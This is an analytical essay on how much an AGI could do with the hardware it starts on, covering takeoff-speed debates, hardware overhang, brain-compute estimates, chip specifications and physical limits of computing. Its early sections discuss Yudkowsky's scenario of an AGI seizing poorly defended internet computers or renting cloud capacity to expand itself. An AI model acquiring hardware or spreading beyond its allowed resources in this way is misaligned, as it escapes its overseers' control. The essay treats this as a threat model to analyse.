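# How well a newly built AGI could use the hardware it starts with: physical and computational limits

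## What an AGI's initial hardware is, and why its limits matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a person. Its initial hardware consists of the chips, memory and network links it can use when it first works, usually those of the cluster that produced it. Writers on catastrophic risk have long disagreed about what such a system could do with that hardware alone. If it could become far more capable than people within days or weeks on existing machines, people would have little time to notice a mistake in its design. If it instead had to wait for new chip factories and power stations, the change would take years, and many people would notice it in advance.

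Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI endangers humanity, described a fast scenario in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In it, an AI system becomes able to improve its own algorithms, and the improvements do not level off. He supposes that it makes large gains through "better use of computing power it already has", or through processing power that it can rent or otherwise get quickly, with no new chip factories. He expects software gains to come first because quick returns can be reinvested sooner. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the gains are reinvested immediately, compared with 100-fold for one that returns that amount once a year.

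The scenario combines several claims, each of which could be false independently of the others: that an AGI would be much smarter than people on the chips it starts with, that it could grow by spreading to other machines, and that extra computing power would make it more capable.

Whether an AGI could surpass human level on its original chips depends on how much spare computing power they have when it first works. The forum post *The first AI probably won't be very smart* (2014) argued that there would be none. It cited a supercomputer that took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity, 2,400 times slower than real time, and concluded that the first AIs would think slowly. Commenters answered that simulating a brain takes far more computation than running the same algorithms directly, which seems right. A sceptical commenter made the better argument that the builders would probably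 need all of the machine's speed just to reach human level, leaving none for going beyond it.

The standard picture of an AGI spreading to other hardware comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Hard Takeoff* (2008). In it, an AGI runs on a thousand processors, and the improvements it plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet or rents a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky contrasts the fivefold growth of hominid brains over five million years with an AI that expands onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. The comparison assumes that a processor on another continent is as useful as one in the next rack, but that depends on the network between them. *Why AI may not foom* (2012), a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, describes hacking as a serious danger but argues that careful planning could keep extra hardware away from a system that was not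 yet superintelligent.

Yudkowsky guessed in *Hard Takeoff* that a 10,000-fold increase in computing might yield only a 10-fold increase in the speed at which the system finds improvements. If that speed grows as some power of computing, the power is one quarter, because 10,000 raised to ¼ is 10. *Why AI may not foom* assumed larger returns to hardware. It modelled intelligence as software quality multiplied by hardware, so that doubling the chips doubles the intelligence, and it still arrived at a slow takeoff. If eighty years of research went into the first AGI, and the AGI then does research as fast as the whole human field, it adds one year's worth of progress to eighty, a little over one per cent a year, and its software takes about 58 years to double in quality. On this model, a hundred times the chips would cut that to about seven months. People who agree on the returns to hardware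 can still disagree about the outcome, because they disagree about how much better the software can get and how hard the improvements are to find. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the growth assumptions behind such scenarios lack support.

Yudkowsky's evidence for decent returns from more hardware is mostly evolutionary. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so evolution did not need a hundredfold increase in hardware to get from something like an ape to a person. That counts against the most pessimistic view, on which each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more computing. But he grants that most of the difference between the species was probably algorithmic. If so, the fourfold growth is weak evidence about what happens when an unchanged program gets more chips. *Effect of marginal hardware on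 artificial general intelligence*, from the forecasting group AI Impacts, also notes that the size of the return depends on which measure of performance one picks.

### Three ways to exceed a person

An AGI could be "much smarter than people" in several ways, which place different demands on a cluster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, roughly as people can do things other animals cannot, and it need not be any faster than a human mind.

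On fixed hardware, an AGI's speed depends on how quickly one copy can take each step of thought, and beyond some point more chips do not make those steps faster. The number of copies that can work together depends on the cluster's total computing power and memory. Higher-quality thinking could come from a larger model, longer thinking on each problem or better algorithms, but the first two use chips that could have run more copies. A scenario in which the first AGI runs as a million copies and thinks a thousand times faster than a person and more deeply than any human scientist may therefore assume that the same chips can be used for several purposes at once.

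Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so the differences matter most at the start. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would finish only a little sooner than one. In general, a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can, except perhaps bring a variety of knowledge and approaches.

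Yudkowsky put the ranking as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He argued, partly from computer science, that a fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, that slow ones often can't imitate a fast one, and that splitting a processor into ten poorly connected parts never improves its performance. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, had based his forecasts on copies of human-equivalent minds and on growth rates that economists can measure. Hanson replied that leaving speed and quality out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible. The ranking is still Yudkowsky's informal judgement. If it is right, though, the number of copies a cluster can run measures only the least valuable use of that cluster.

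### The hardware overhang

Yudkowsky wrote about a "hardware overhang" in 2008. He noted that processors ran at two billion cycles per second while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times per second, and he suspected that a midsize cluster with the right program could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. People did not yet know how to program such fast machines to think, and he expected a sudden jump once somebody found out.

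In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg turned this into an argument about timing. Several AI researchers had predicted from hardware trends that cheap computing would soon match the brain and that software for human-level AI would follow. Shulman and Sandberg asked what happens if the software is late. Sandberg summarized the argument in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to develop, AGI arrives as soon as somebody can afford a big enough machine. That machine has little room for further copies, so growth depends on getting more hardware. If the software is hard to develop, chips keep improving for decades after they match the brain. The first working program then has far more computing available than it needs, and can run as many copies at once, or as faster or larger versions. Change should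 therefore be gradual if AGI arrives early and abrupt if it arrives late. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

The argument overlooks a difference that was easy to miss in 2010, between the hardware needed to create an AGI and the hardware needed to run it. Systems that learn from data take far more computing to create than to run, so even an early AGI, built at the limit of what anyone could afford, would start on a cluster much larger than one copy needs. The LessWrong post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) estimates that the training hardware could run millions of copies. Sandberg's picture would still apply if the first AGI reached human level only by thinking at enormous length, using thousands of chips on each problem.

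The term "hardware overhang" has come to have several meanings. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* describes new algorithms that use existing computing far more efficiently than earlier ones. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers' use of several definitions at once and offers another, about how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. The AI Impacts definition fits the dispute about initial hardware best, because one can quantify the overhang by dividing the computing available by what one human-level copy needs.

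*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds such a ratio into a model of takeoff. In the model, a capability can be deployed only when the infrastructure supports at least as much computing as the capability requires. For illustration, the paper sets the requirement for superintelligence at 100 times that for AGI and lets physical computing grow at 0.25 per year. With no headroom at the start and continuously compounding growth, the wait for superintelligence is ln(100)/0.25, or about 18 years. Tenfold headroom halves the wait, and hundredfold headroom removes it. Better algorithms also shorten it by lowering the requirement. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that much of the disagreement about takeoff speed comes from different estimates of the overhang.

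### Digital advantages and fundamental limits

The fullest recent treatment is *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is a fairly low bar. But it sets a very high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

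AI systems can already do some of this. By late 2026 they had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, in the proof-checking language Lean. They had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. But Genewein and colleagues consider current models clearly weak at learning on the job, handling very long contexts and planning robustly.

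They doubt that machines would stop near the human level, because digital systems have advantages that grow with computing power. An AI can take in and produce information faster than a person (current models read several books in seconds), think faster or follow more lines of thought at once, and hold far more in working memory. It can move from one computer to another. Operators can copy it perfectly, memories included, and pause or restart the copies. Identical copies can also pool what they learn, including by sharing adjustments to their internal numbers. Each of these advantages uses some physical resource, so a fixed cluster limits them all.

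Genewein and colleagues also list limits that no degree of intelligence removes. The speed of light limits how fast information can travel, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information and a maximum amount of information that a given space can hold. Experiments on organisms or economies run in real time unless they can be simulated precisely enough. Building things takes time and materials, measurements have finite precision, and some mathematical problems are intractable or undecidable for any solver. Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits do not easily settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. The limits are even less informative about an AGI's first cluster, which would run into ordinary engineering constraints long before it approached the limits set by physics. Genewein and colleagues name two of these engineering constraints, how fast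 chips read their memory and the links between chips, and warn that moving data can end up taking longer than computing with it.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which are larger scale, new kinds of algorithm, organized collectives of AGIs, and AI that improves AI. Most of the growth they project comes from outside the initial hardware. They estimate that "effective compute", which is computing adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. On a fixed cluster, only the gains from algorithms remain, about threefold a year, or sixfold on a higher estimate that they also cite. Those rates reflect research led by people. For the fast scenario, the AGI would have to speed up this research a great deal while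 sharing its chips with the experiments that the research requires.

### Models and chips

Current leading systems are built around language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers called parameters. A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model. During inference the model computes one token from all the text so far, adds it to the text, and repeats. In the basic procedure, each step in a long chain of reasoning therefore has to wait for the one before.

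A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. A copy is one running instance with its own stream of tokens. Many copies can share one set of parameters in memory, but each needs some memory of its own for the text it is working on.

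An AI chip combines arithmetic units with a store of fast memory. Its performance depends on its FLOP/s, the size of its memory, and its memory bandwidth, which is the number of bytes it can read from that memory per second. To produce a token, the chips must move the parameters from memory to the arithmetic units, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic for that one token. Operators therefore batch tokens from many copies of the AGI, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to all of them. Larger batches raise utilization, the share of the chip's peak arithmetic that does useful work, but they don't make an individual copy faster.

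The bandwidth of a network between chips is the number of bytes it can carry per second, and its latency is the delay before even the smallest message arrives. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cable, but they can't reduce latency below the time a signal takes to travel the distance. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so two machines 6,000 kilometres apart need at least 60 milliseconds to exchange a question and an answer.

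### A running example

A fixed example makes the different limits comparable. Take a model of 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, with 100 layers (the successive stages of its computation) and a width of 12,288 (the number of values passed from one layer to the next for each token). These figures are roughly consistent, since a standard layer holds about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, which gives 181 billion over 100 layers. The model is dense, so it uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so a sparse model of the same size would need less arithmetic. Processing one token takes the dense model 4×10¹¹ FLOP. Its parameters fill 200 GB, so storing them takes at least three of the chips described below.

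The cluster has 100,000 chips.

| | One chip | Whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-bit operations per second | 2×10¹⁵ | 2×10²⁰ |
| Memory | 80 GB | 8 million GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 335,000 TB/s |

NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a chip released in 2022, lists almost 4×10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes a mode that skips zeros, and an ordinary dense model gets half. At that lower rate, the chip can do about 600 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A one-byte parameter needs only 2 operations per token, so the chip has to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the parameter to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. If it served a single copy of the model, one token at a time, it would use about a third of one per cent of its arithmetic capacity.

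Newer chips are better on every line of the table. The Blackwell generation, which followed the H100 from late 2024, has a little more than twice the H100's arithmetic speed, memory and bandwidth. Its successor, Rubin, is planned for the second half of 2026 with 288 GB of memory and roughly 20 TB/s of bandwidth. Blackwell's arithmetic speed and bandwidth grew by about the same factor, so it still does between 500 and 600 operations per byte and still needs large batches.

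The cluster is also small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The smallest of the five leading developers it tracks, SpaceXAI, had about 615,000 at the end of 2025. Not all of these chips would be available to a new AGI, since about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to serving its users. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their hardware, so which chips an AGI starts with and which it could rent depends partly on contracts. A developer with seventeen times the chips could run about seventeen times as many copies of the example model, but each copy would run at the same speed.

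## How much computing human-level thought requires

The size of a hardware overhang depends on how much computing one copy of a human-level AGI needs. Most estimates start from the human brain, because it already does what an AGI would have to do. If some number of FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, an AGI needs no more than that, and a better design might need less.

The most thorough attempt to find such a number is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. His shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge across a river that already has a steel one. If you work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, you know that this many are enough, but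 you don't know the fewest you could use.

The bound rests on several assumptions. A non-quantum computer must be able in principle to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Only inputs and outputs count, so a program that reviews a scientific paper as well as an average reviewer has matched that reviewer, however it works. The computer must have enough memory, and enough memory bandwidth, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Somebody must also have written or trained the right software. This last assumption matters most for an AGI's first cluster, because the brain is evidence of how much computing a good design needs, and the first working AGI could be a wasteful design that needs far more computing.

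### Counting spikes

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which act on other neurons through junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main approach, the "mechanistic method", estimates the arithmetic needed to model this signalling closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. A process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out, so the model can ignore most of the cell's chemistry. The central calculation is:

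FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Many earlier estimates assumed rates around 100. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate as an average across all neurons. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also overstate the average, because they tend to miss neurons that seldom fire. Multiplying the range of firing rates by the range for the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses each second.

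The amount of computation needed per spike is the least certain factor. Carlsmith's low figure is one FLOP, because an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse, and a single addition captures that. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough for this addition. His high figure is 100 FLOP, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect changes over 20 milliseconds and leaves a margin for other complications.

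The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with a logarithmic midpoint of 10¹⁵. A full model must also work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, which for 100 billion neurons again totals 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computation needed for learning fits within the same range. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as those involving the brain's non-neuronal cells, to add little. The agreement between these ranges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith says he did not derive them independently. He started from one FLOP per spike and looked at what a margin of ten to a hundred times would cover.

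The physicist Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave a reason for estimating the brain's computation at the level of synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), he notes that neurons do not differ much across species. If each neuron did a great deal of hidden computation, this would also have to be true in simple animals with very few neurons, which he finds implausible.

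The estimate could still be much too low. It counts no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than simple models assume. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which would be 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, since a smaller network might do as well.

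The estimate could also be much too high, because the same method greatly overestimates the computing power of a chip whose design is known. NVIDIA's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked, and who allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle, would estimate 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. Groups of neurons also seem to be redundant. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

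### Other ways to get a number

Carlsmith's other methods produce a much wider spread.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes through synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Networks that predict the retina's spikes | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers, compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
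| Limit | The brain's energy supply | 10¹⁹ to 7×10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |

The functional method starts with the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a billion calculations per second would be enough to detect edges and motion as the retina does. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the retina. Part of the gap arises because the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion. But much of it may arise because reproducing the retina's spikes takes more computation than doing its job. Estimates based on the visual cortex depend on how much of its capacity is used to classify images, and Carlsmith calls his own inputs "very made-up".

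The limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Kaplan thought the result was a reasonable but very loose upper bound, comparing it to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. The communication method compares the brain's internal data traffic with a computer's and assumes the two have similar ratios of traffic to arithmetic. Carlsmith did not vet those figures.

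In "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?" (2020), Joe Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10 per cent.

More recent work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, from a literature it describes as spanning 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and acknowledges that there is no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives much higher estimates of 8.6×10¹⁶ to 1.7×10¹⁸ by one method and 6.2×10¹⁸ by another. The first method assumes that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the most their recovery time allows. At one spike per second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the average firing rate, the same calculation gives roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

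### Running the algorithm without the neurons

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes revised Carlsmith's estimate downwards. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, then a top consumer graphics card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and an 85 per cent chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He set a high bar for "human-level", requiring the system to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. But his estimates are for roughly three years after the method for building such a system becomes widely known, which allows time for efficiency work.

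Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a better guess than 10¹⁵ and the lower firing rate is more likely, so he lowers the estimate of spikes through synapses to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ per second. At one FLOP per spike through a synapse, the brain needs at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, compared with the graphics card's 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes considers even this estimate generous, because it covers the computing needed to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In his view, programmers who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for a chip and reduce the computing required by perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits he does not justify that number.

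In December 2025 he added the example of emulators for the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful emulator struggled to get it running in real time on a 3-gigahertz PC, though rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. This is good evidence that excessive fidelity takes a lot of computing power. But even the rough emulators needed a clock about eight times as fast as the console's, so moving a program to unfamiliar hardware also takes extra computing power, and nobody knows how much extra it would take for the brain.

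### How much a brain remembers

An AGI must also fit into memory. If each synapse stores about a byte, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses the upper figure. Byrnes argued for less than 100 billion bits (about 10 GB), or under a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

Byrnes based his estimate on a comparison between people and GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and that it contains 100 times as much knowledge as any person about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of these subjects would then take about 1 GB. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. The graphics card can read that much from its memory 100 times per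 second, which Byrnes thought was very likely enough for thinking at human speed.

A commenter objected that this assumes a 2022 language model already stores everything that human-level language ability requires, which is the hardest part of the question. Another mentioned Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that those books alone would take about 3 GB, and possibly much more.

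In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB. He also conceded that he had confused the useful information in a memory with its capacity. A brain may need much spare capacity to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until evidence for one of them builds up. He left his headline probabilities unchanged, saying that he had already allowed for such errors. The correction still matters for the claim about a single card, because an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory. A system that needed 100 GB would not fit on it, and the card's bandwidth would allow only ten full reads per second.

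Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain Efficiency*, made a more technical objection in the comments. Graphics cards reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimated that running a brain model on such hardware would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Reading a byte from memory for each synaptic operation would also take 10¹⁴ bytes per second, a hundred times the card's bandwidth. He argued that compressing the knowledge would not help, because compact representations take more computation to use.

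Byrnes answered that GPT-3 is compact and yet doesn't seem to use more arithmetic than the brain. He estimated that a tenth of the cortex uses 3×10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, the time a thought might take, and that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 uses a tenth of that. The usual 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² for GPT-3, a third of the brain's figure. Cannell agreed that the two were similar within the uncertainty, but pointed out that memory bandwidth limits GPT-3 too when it runs. The comparison also treats one token as equivalent to one human thought, which is very loose.

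If Cannell is right about memory, a brain-like AGI would need a minimum number of chips to hold its parameters. A hundred terabytes would fill 1,250 of the 80 GB chips in the running example. But copies can share those parameters, and in a comment on *Brain Efficiency* Cannell estimates that about 1,000 graphics processors could run about 1,000 instances of one brain-sized network. Once there were enough chips for the first copy, running several hundred more would then take little extra hardware.

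Byrnes also listed ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with brute force. He also mentioned unknown unknowns, a mistake in the memory argument that would push the requirement to 10 to 100 terabytes, and an AGI design full of unnecessary parts. Missing principles and unnecessary parts are both quite likely in a first AGI, even if later systems avoid them. Byrnes argued that a small group might discover a much better algorithm using modest hardware, in reply to people who expect the first AGI to barely fit on the world's largest cluster. That is possible, but the leading systems so far have come from developers with very large clusters.

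### The extreme estimates

Yudkowsky has suggested far lower requirements. He said that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also said he would not be surprised if human programmers got AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though it might take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim.

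One objection concerns vision. A system that sees as people do must perform at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second contains about 9 million pixels per second, and early 286 chips ran at roughly 6 to 12 million cycles per second, or about one cycle per pixel. This counts against such a chip matching everything a person does, but the objection does not apply to an AGI that only reads text.

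Memory is the more general problem, since a 286 can address only 16 MB. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out the rest as needed. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about smaller machines. The Commodore 64, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not hold even an uncompressed list of the 20,000 words in a typical vocabulary. A machine with 512 kilobytes could hold about 5,000 words, with 100 bytes each to describe their meaning. But at 100 bytes per word, 20,000 words take only 2 MB, so vocabulary alone doesn't rule out the 286. The case against it depends on how much an AGI has to know about the world, and there is no good measurement of that.

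Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offered a better reason to take small numbers seriously. A program can play chess far better than any person while using much less computing than an insect's brain, though people once thought that good chess required the full power of a human mind. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no larger than a crow's, but designed for science, would beat people at science. He also said that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does. The chess example doesn't show how much better, so that question remains open.

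At the high end, 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-parity AGI five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound, or the peak output of 150 chips in the running example. Byrnes wondered whether the forecasters had assumed no important progress in algorithms. He also noted that the Metaculus test was much easier than his own, so a huge language model might pass it by brute force. Both estimates could therefore be right because they may describe different systems.

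### What language models use

The running example's model spends 4×10¹¹ FLOP on each token, so one copy's arithmetic depends only on how fast it writes.

| Speed of one copy | FLOP/s | Share of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ | Share of Byrnes's 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 4×10¹² | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 tokens per second | 4×10¹³ | 4% | 40% |

Ten tokens per second is about 450 words per minute, three times as fast as people normally talk. To use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the copy would have to write 2,500 tokens per second. A model with 5 trillion parameters would use that much computing power at 100 tokens per second.

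The example model does not necessarily have 4 per cent of a person's ability, since the same network with random parameters would do exactly the same arithmetic and produce gibberish. Rates per second also don't account for how long a task takes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain uses about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP in an eight-hour day, enough for 72 million tokens from the example model. An AGI that needed fewer tokens than that for a day's work would use less arithmetic than a person, but one that succeeded only by trying thousands of long chains of reasoning could use more.

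Models can also reach the same test score with very different amounts of arithmetic. In 2022 Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored about 69 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Two years later Microsoft's Phi-3-mini matched that score with 3.8 billion parameters, using about 1/140 of the arithmetic per token. At one byte per parameter, it fits in 4 GB.

An exam measures only some abilities, and Phi-3-mini did poorly on trivia questions. Its developers attributed this to the model being too small to store many facts. A search engine can supply many of those. The developers also trained Phi-3-mini partly on text written by larger models, so those models had to exist first. If AGI follows the same pattern, the first version will need much more hardware than versions built a few years later.

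## How far brains and chips are from the physical limits of computing

Physics sets a minimum on the energy each operation takes. In late 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave a lot of room for better machines. Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the limit for any practical computer, so an AGI would have little room to improve on it quickly.

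### The limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 3×10⁻²¹ joules. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel explains that this minimum follows almost directly from the definition of temperature. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the computer's entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, and temperature determines how much energy that takes.

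The brain uses about 20 W, which at body temperature and the Landauer minimum is enough for about 7×10²¹ bit erasures per second. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), accepts this as a rough upper bound. He warns that a rigorous version would take a large research project, since Landauer's formula describes a single bit in contact with one heat source, and the brain constantly takes in new information. An arithmetic operation erases many bits. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy allows about 500 erasures for an eight-bit multiplication in an ordinary digital circuit, so 20 W could power only about 10¹⁹ such multiplications per second.

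No signal can travel faster than light, so a message needs at least d/c seconds to cross a distance d, where c is 300,000 kilometres per second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light in a vacuum travels only 16 cm during one clock cycle of an H100. Parts of a machine that are further apart than that cannot use each other's results within the same cycle.

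Two other limits are too remote to matter here. Under Bremermann's limit, a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, or about 10⁵⁰ per kilogram. The whole cluster in the running example does 2×10²⁰ operations per second. Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R and energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 cm, that is about 10⁴² bits, while the cluster's entire memory holds fewer than 10¹⁷.

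### Energy per operation

A chip's energy per operation is its power divided by its operations per second. The H100 draws 700 W. Rubin, two generations later, draws about 1.8 kW and performs about 50×10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips imply that each chip performs about 17.5×10¹⁵ eight-bit or 4×10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. The table gives energy in femtojoules (1 fJ = 10⁻¹⁵ J).

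| | Energy per operation | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), sixteen-bit | 700 fJ | 240 million |
| H100, eight-bit | 350 fJ | 120 million |
| Rubin (2026), sixteen-bit | 450 fJ | 160 million |
| Rubin, eight-bit | 100 fJ | 36 million |
| Rubin, four-bit | 36 fJ | 13 million |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 fJ | 7 million |

Most of the improvement in energy per operation since 2022 comes from using numbers with fewer bits. At sixteen bits, Rubin still uses about two thirds as much energy per operation as the H100.

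The chips' figures are also peak ratings, while the brain's 20 W covers everything it does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* takes 1,000 fJ per operation as a realistic average for AI hardware in 2026, after allowing for data movement, cooling and idle time. By that figure, the brain is about 50 times as efficient as the hardware. But the brain's row depends on how many operations the brain performs per second. Over Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, its energy per operation could be anywhere from 2,000 fJ to 0.2 fJ.

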